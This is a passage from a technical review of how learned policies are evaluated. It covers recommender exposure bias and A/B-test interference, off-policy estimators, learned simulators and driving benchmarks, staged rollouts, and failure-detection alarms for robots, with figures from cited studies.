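In the two-week live test with millions of Spotify users, the new model increased songs streamed by 0.75% and minutes played by 0.50%, and reduced skips by 0.61%. The 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero. The two versions had performed about equally on logged data, so an offline test would not have shown the improvement. The result is consistent with the researchers' explanation, but they compared only two versions live, and another kind of penalty might have worked as well.

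*Representation Curriculum* (Ebrahimzadeh, Baharlouei and Bagherjeiran, 2026) addresses a related shortcut in product search at eBay. A product's past clicks and sales predict its future sales well, but they also depend on how often the platform showed it, and new listings have no past clicks or sales. The method first trains the model only on features such as the product's description and price. It then adds the historical features, using a penalty or a restriction to preserve what the model learned in the first stage.

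On MovieLens, a model trained on all features from the start predicted which films users would like with an AUC of 0.678, which fell to 0.580 when the researchers removed the films' rating histories. The staged method was slightly less accurate on films with histories (0.664) but much more accurate on films without them (0.661). In a live test in sponsored product search, the staged method gave new listings more exposure and faster sales, with no clear change in the platform's overall results.

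A third approach adds the system's past recommendations to the model's input. Most generative recommenders take only the user's actions as input, so they have no record of a product that the system showed ten times without a click. *LoopMemGR* (Qian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a record of up to 1,000 past recommendations per user, including those the user ignored, and compresses it into 16 extra inputs. The model can then compare what the system recommended with how the user responded.

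This raised the share of clicked products that appeared among the model's top 20 from 11.6% to 20.4% on data from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The share rose from 4.7% to 6.8% on a public dataset of beauty products, for which the researchers had to reconstruct the past recommendations.

These are offline results, and exposure bias makes them hard to interpret. Taobao's users could click only on products they encountered, often because an earlier recommender had shown them those products. A record of that recommender's past decisions can help a model predict what the recommender would show next, and therefore what users could click, even if the record contains no information about what users would prefer. The gain could shrink once the new model chose which products to show. Qian and colleagues don't report an A/B test that would show whether it does.

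### What an A/B test can miss

A company runs an A/B test to learn how results would change if every user had the new version instead of the old one. The difference between the groups measures this only if one user's version doesn't affect other users. Recommenders often violate this condition, because both versions retrain on the pooled clicks of both groups. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) gives the example of a new version that puts more weight on viewing time and so recommends more long videos. The pooled data then differ from what either version would produce alone.

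*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment on a large platform that found this kind of spillover, which researchers call symbiosis bias. The platform assigned whole countries to either the new version of the algorithm or the existing one, to limit the chance that friends in different groups influenced each other. The new version recommended more recently published content, and its users consumed more of it. Users in the control group began to do the same, although their algorithm had not changed.

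Pooling data can also hide slow changes. Suppose 5% of users receive a new version for two weeks, all users are equally active, and both versions retrain on the pooled data. Then 95% of the new records come from users of the old version. The new version might gradually narrow the range of products if it produced all the data, but the test would barely create those conditions. Any narrowing that did occur would affect both groups' models, so comparing the groups would partly cancel it out.

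The same problem can make a benefit look smaller than it is. If both groups in the eBay test used the same sales records, a new listing that sold well in one group would also have had a stronger sales record in the other. The test would then have understated how much the staged method helped new listings.

An A/B test can even favour the wrong version. Suppose the two options from the earlier case, which succeed 60% and 40% of the time, are videos that viewers may like. A greedy version, which tries each video once and then follows the higher average, has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck on the worse one. If it runs alone for 10,000 visits, its expected loss from this is 320 likes. An exploring version shows the video with the higher average except on 5% of visits, when it picks at random. Over the same number of visits, it loses about 50 likes through its random picks, plus some while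 it learns.

If the two versions share data in an A/B test, the greedy version learns from the exploring version's random picks. It soon settles on the better video and then loses almost nothing, while the exploring version still shows the worse video some of the time. The greedy version therefore scores higher in the test, although it would do worse than the exploring version if the platform gave it to everyone.

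Li and colleagues prove this for a general class of bandit problems. A greedy algorithm's regret grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$ when it runs alone, but stays below a constant when it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm. The exploring algorithm is therefore better by order $T$, while the test shows the greedy one ahead by order $\log T$. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still ranks the two correctly. Real recommenders are more complicated than these bandits, but they also have to choose between showing what has worked and trying something else.

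Companies often give a new version to more users in stages, and the researchers also propose tracking the average result across both groups during this rollout. If the average falls as the apparent winner receives more traffic, the test has probably picked the wrong version. In the video example, moving visits to the greedy version leaves it fewer random picks to learn from.

Keeping the two groups' data separate would remove the interference, but each version would learn from less data, and the company would have to train and store separate models for every test. Switching all users back and forth between the versions avoids splitting them into groups, but a purchase made under one version may result from an earlier recommendation by the other. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* proposes keeping the pooled data and training another model to estimate how likely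 each record was to come from each group. Each version then trains with more weight on the records it would probably have produced.

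## Testing a learned policy before and during use

An A/B test exposes real users to a policy that may be bad, so engineers usually want some evidence about the policy first. They can check its predictions against old logs, use those logs to estimate the reward it would have received, or run it in a simulator. The table shows which failures each test can reveal. A response at scale is a change in people or markets that appears only once the policy makes a large share of the decisions.

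| Test | Errors on self-generated histories | Environment shift | Response at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out logs | No | Only with logs from the new conditions | No |
| Reward estimated from logs | If the log contains similar histories | Only with logs from the new conditions | No |
| Simulator | If it is accurate in the situations the policy reaches | Only shifts that somebody simulates | Only if it models the response |
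| Staged release | Yes | If the shift happens during the trial | Only in the later stages |
| A few random actions | Rarely | If the shift changes which action is best | Only after it has happened |
| Alarm for unfamiliar inputs | If they look unfamiliar | If it makes inputs look unfamiliar | If it makes inputs look unfamiliar |

### Prediction error and a robot that never moves

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, measured how well prediction error indicates whether a robot arm will succeed in dropping a ball in a basket. Cowling trained four policy designs on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured the prediction error of 82 trained models on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared those errors with the results of 930 attempts on the real arm.

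Within each design, models with lower error tended to succeed more often, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success about as well as error did. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, error had no clear relation to success.

Across designs, the relation was reversed, and higher error went with more success. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between the two was +0.90, and the design with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Part of this comes from scoring the designs over different numbers of future steps, such as 24 for one and 100 for another. But two VLAs that were both scored over 50 steps, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost the same error and succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts, respectively.

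Most of that difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's attempts and 96% of attempts by the design with the lowest error. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Among the SmolVLA attempts in which the arm did move, error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81. The study covers one task on one arm, so the exact figures may not carry over to other tasks or arms.

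*Critical Interval MSE* (2026) reports that error tracks success better when researchers measure it only at the moments that matter most for the task. The measure can still penalise a policy for a valid approach that no demonstrator used.

### Reweighting logged outcomes

Importance weighting estimates reward instead of prediction error. It gives more weight to logged runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If run $i$ earned a total reward of $R_i$, the estimate for a new policy $\pi$ from $n$ runs under the logging policy $f$ is

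$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid H_t^i)}{f(a_t^i\mid H_t^i)}\right)R_i .$$

The same ratio appeared in the bound for DPT. The method works well for a single day. If the shop's log contains random prices from a menu of five and the new policy always charges 5 euros, a fifth of the records match the policy. Each of those gets a weight of 5 and the rest get zero, so the estimate is roughly the average revenue on days when the price was 5 euros.

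A fixed ten-day plan matches only about one logged run in 9.8 million, so the estimate from a log of 100,000 runs is almost always zero. If one run matches, the estimate is about 98 times what that run earned. The average estimate over many such logs would be correct, but the shop has only one log. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) notes that, under some assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of steps.

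One variant weights each day's reward using only the choices made up to that day. In the example, about 20,000 runs match on the first day, 32 match through the fifth, and one or two through the seventh. This variant uses more of the log, but it doesn't always reduce the variance (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*).

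*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product of action-probability ratios by comparing how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action there. Those frequencies are hard to estimate without knowing how the environment behaves. The method also helps less with a transformer that reads its whole history, because if each history counts as a separate situation, the ratio of frequencies is the same long product.

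All these methods assume that the logging policy sometimes took each action the new policy would take, and that the log contains everything that influenced its choices. If an owner raised prices before festivals that the log doesn't mention, high prices will look more profitable than they are.

### Learned values and learned simulators

Fitted Q-evaluation replaces the weights with predictions. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) describes training a neural network to predict the total future reward of each action if the new policy makes all later choices. This avoids the long product of weights, but the network can misjudge actions that are rare in the log, as the value-predicting transformers did in the bandit tests.

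*Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) describes doubly robust estimation, which combines predicted rewards with importance weights, using the weights only to correct errors in the predictions. Suppose a model predicts 54 euros a day at a price of 5, but logged days at that price averaged 50. The weighted correction is −4 euros, which brings the estimate to 50. When the model's predictions are more accurate, the corrections are smaller, so the weights add less noise.

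A learned simulator predicts what happens after each action. In robotics, it is often a video generator. The policy reads a generated camera image and chooses an action, and the simulator then generates the next image. Unlike a test on logs, this makes the policy act on a history that results from its own actions.

Reported agreement between simulated and real-robot results is often high. *RoboWorld* (2026) found a correlation of 0.989 between simulated results and a real-world leaderboard across eight policies. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose simulator learned from a robot's undirected play, reported 0.88.

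A simulator's estimated success rates can correlate strongly with the true rates and still contain errors that matter when a team chooses between good policies. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison simulator's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true success rates of eight policies but were 12 to 18 percentage points too low for the best three. The paper's own simulator ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 points on average, although the true rates came from a conventional simulator. In *DreamTrue* (2026), simulators made the opposite error, generating successful endings for failed grasps, and both errors make good and bad policies look more alike.

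A learned simulator can also go out of distribution. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real performance were strongly correlated, but every starting position came from the simulator's training distribution, so the result provides little evidence about an environment shift.

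### Driving scores with and without driving

Driving researchers have compared logged and interactive tests more often than most other researchers. In an open-loop test, a model receives a recorded camera frame and proposes a path that does not affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the proposed path and renders the resulting view.

The oldest open-loop scores measure how far a model's planned path is from the human driver's. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) got their best results on such a test from a model that received only the centre line of the route and no information about other vehicles. A low error on such a test is therefore not evidence that a model can handle traffic.

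*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark that executes each four-second plan in a simplified simulation and checks for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of score with closed-loop results for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.83. Distance from the human path had almost no correlation with closed-loop results. Adding a second stage that tests the planner from rendered views near the place where its first plan ended raised the correlation to 0.89. The 83 planners included very crude ones, such as cars that hold a constant speed, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to get.

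*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for eight methods and finds a rank correlation of 0.90 between scores on NAVSIM and on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The correlation is only 0.60 among the five methods with the highest NAVSIM scores. One cautious model falls from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive, apparently because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving more heavily. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.36 between distance error and closed-loop score, but the seven pairs it lists yield −0.14. With so few methods, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

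The agreement can disappear in newer simulators, which reconstruct real streets from recordings. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran the following models in three of these simulators.

| Model | NAVSIM | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
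| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| Rank correlation with NAVSIM | – | −0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Two of the six models, py123d_garage and Lao Siji, had trained by driving in AlpaSim. Without them, the correlations are −0.20, 0.80 and 0.80, though four models are too few to establish much. NAVSIM scores may miss much of what a model gains from practising on its own mistakes.

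In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, four models' plans for turns succeeded 86% to 95% of the time. In closed loop, the same models completed 9% to 68% of turns, even though the rule for success was more lenient. NAVSIM's test situations all lie on or near the human driver's path, so a model never has to deal with the results of its own steering.

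An experiment with py123d_garage used the same model throughout and changed only whether a human or the model had driven to the positions it planned from. Inside a junction, the planned point two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor in 2% to 3% of frames when the human had driven and in 12% when the model had. The researchers also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan to cancel the car's error in direction, which was typically less than two degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while the same rotations with a random sign rescued 3.

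Closed-loop results can also depend on the simulator. WA-JEPA completed 68% of turns in HUGSIM and 9% in AlpaSim. Developers had trained five of the models, or reported their results, in one of the three simulators. Those models completed an average of 64% of turns in that simulator and 36% in the other two. A team that tests in only one simulator could therefore miss an environment shift, even though the model acts on its own histories. Many simulators, including *DriveE2E* (2025), also replay the recorded movements of other road users, so those road users never respond to the car.

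Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result from the driving company Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. As they trained one family of transformers with more computation, both prediction error and closed-loop failures fell steadily. They suggest that earlier studies found the two measures disagreed because the models compared differed in many other ways. Their definition of failure included making much more or much less progress than the human driver, so the closed-loop score partly measured imitation. As with Cowling's robot arm, both measures may improve with scale even if prediction error cannot identify the better of two equally large models.

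Open-loop training can make driving worse. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), AutoVLA passed safely through a set of conflicts with other road users in 59.5% of attempts, but in only 22.7% after further open-loop training. Two rounds of closed-loop training raised the rate to 78.5%.

### Releasing a policy in stages

A staged release lets the policy act on its own histories in the real environment. Starting with a small share of decisions limits the harm from a bad policy but can easily miss rare failures. Even after 300 uses without a failure, the true failure rate could be 1%, because a policy with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 uses without failing.

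Early stages can also mislead when the world's response depends on how widely the policy is used. In the earlier video platform example, the stable promotion level is 13.33 and the optimal level is 20. Suppose viewers' interest depends on the platform's average promotion level, and the company tries a level of 20 on a share of its pages.

| Share of pages at level 20 | Payoff per page at 20 | Payoff per page at 13.33 | Average payoff |
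|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67.0 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| 10% | 70.0 | 91.1 | 89.0 |
| 50% | 83.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| 100% | 100.0 | – | 100.0 |

At every intermediate stage, the old level looks better than the new one because pages at the old level benefit from the extra interest without paying for more promotion. Yet switching completely would raise the payoff from 88.9 to 100. Measuring the average across all pages gives the right answer, but at a 1% share that average rises by only about 0.001, too little to detect in practice. A harmful response can stay hidden in the same way. For example, a traffic jam may form only once a navigation service sends most drivers down the same road.

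### What a few random actions cost

An engineer can keep every available action appearing in the logs by making a small share of choices at random and recording their probabilities. In the shop where a price of 5 euros earns 50 euros a day, a price picked at random from 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 euros earns 46 euros a day on average. Randomising the price on 5% of days therefore costs an average of 20 cents a day, or 0.4% of revenue.

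In return, every price is tried on at least 1% of days, whatever the policy prefers. A single shop would learn slowly because it would try each of the other prices only three or four times a year. A chain of 1,000 similar shops would try each one about ten times a day and could soon notice if a different price became the best. The randomly chosen prices are also unrelated to anything the log leaves out, such as a festival.

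These records support estimates for single decisions far better than for long plans, because a particular ten-day sequence of unpopular prices would occur by chance once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Average harm is also the wrong measure where one action can do serious damage. A car can't steer at random for 5% of a journey, so engineers would have to randomise only among actions they already consider safe.

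### Alarms for unfamiliar inputs

An alarm can run alongside a policy and alert a person, or stop the policy, when something looks unfamiliar. A common way to set its threshold is conformal prediction. Suppose a team records 19 successful runs, notes the highest unfamiliarity score in each, and sets the threshold at the largest of those 19 scores. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold and setting off the alarm. This method limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many failures the alarm will miss.

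Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared several such scores for robot policies. The best score in each test averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures that set off the alarm and the share of successes that don't. A team that had to choose one score in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

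The guarantee on false alarms does not hold when the environment changes. When the robots started with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds set under familiar conditions flagged most runs, including, in some cases, nearly all the successful ones. Thresholds set under the new conditions worked better, but setting them requires successful runs in those conditions.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on four surgical training tasks. Its alarm checks whether the camera view changes as expected after the robot's commands. The alarm caught 95.6% of failures, with false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. When the researchers trained it four times, these rates averaged 93.4% and 4.7%. But they deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper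 open, and such failures may be easier to detect than a policy's own.

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of runs and the alarm performs at those average rates. In 1,000 runs, the alarm would catch about 9 of the 10 failures and also interrupt about 47 successful runs. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore adds a second model that filters out harmless anomalies. The shop's pricing network could need a similar check, because ten days at 5 euros may be unlike anything in its training data and still be the right policy.

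Conversely, a failure can go undetected because it looks familiar. This could happen with Cowling's motionless arm, because the original demonstrations also began with the arm at rest. Catching it requires a different alarm, such as a time limit for the first movement.
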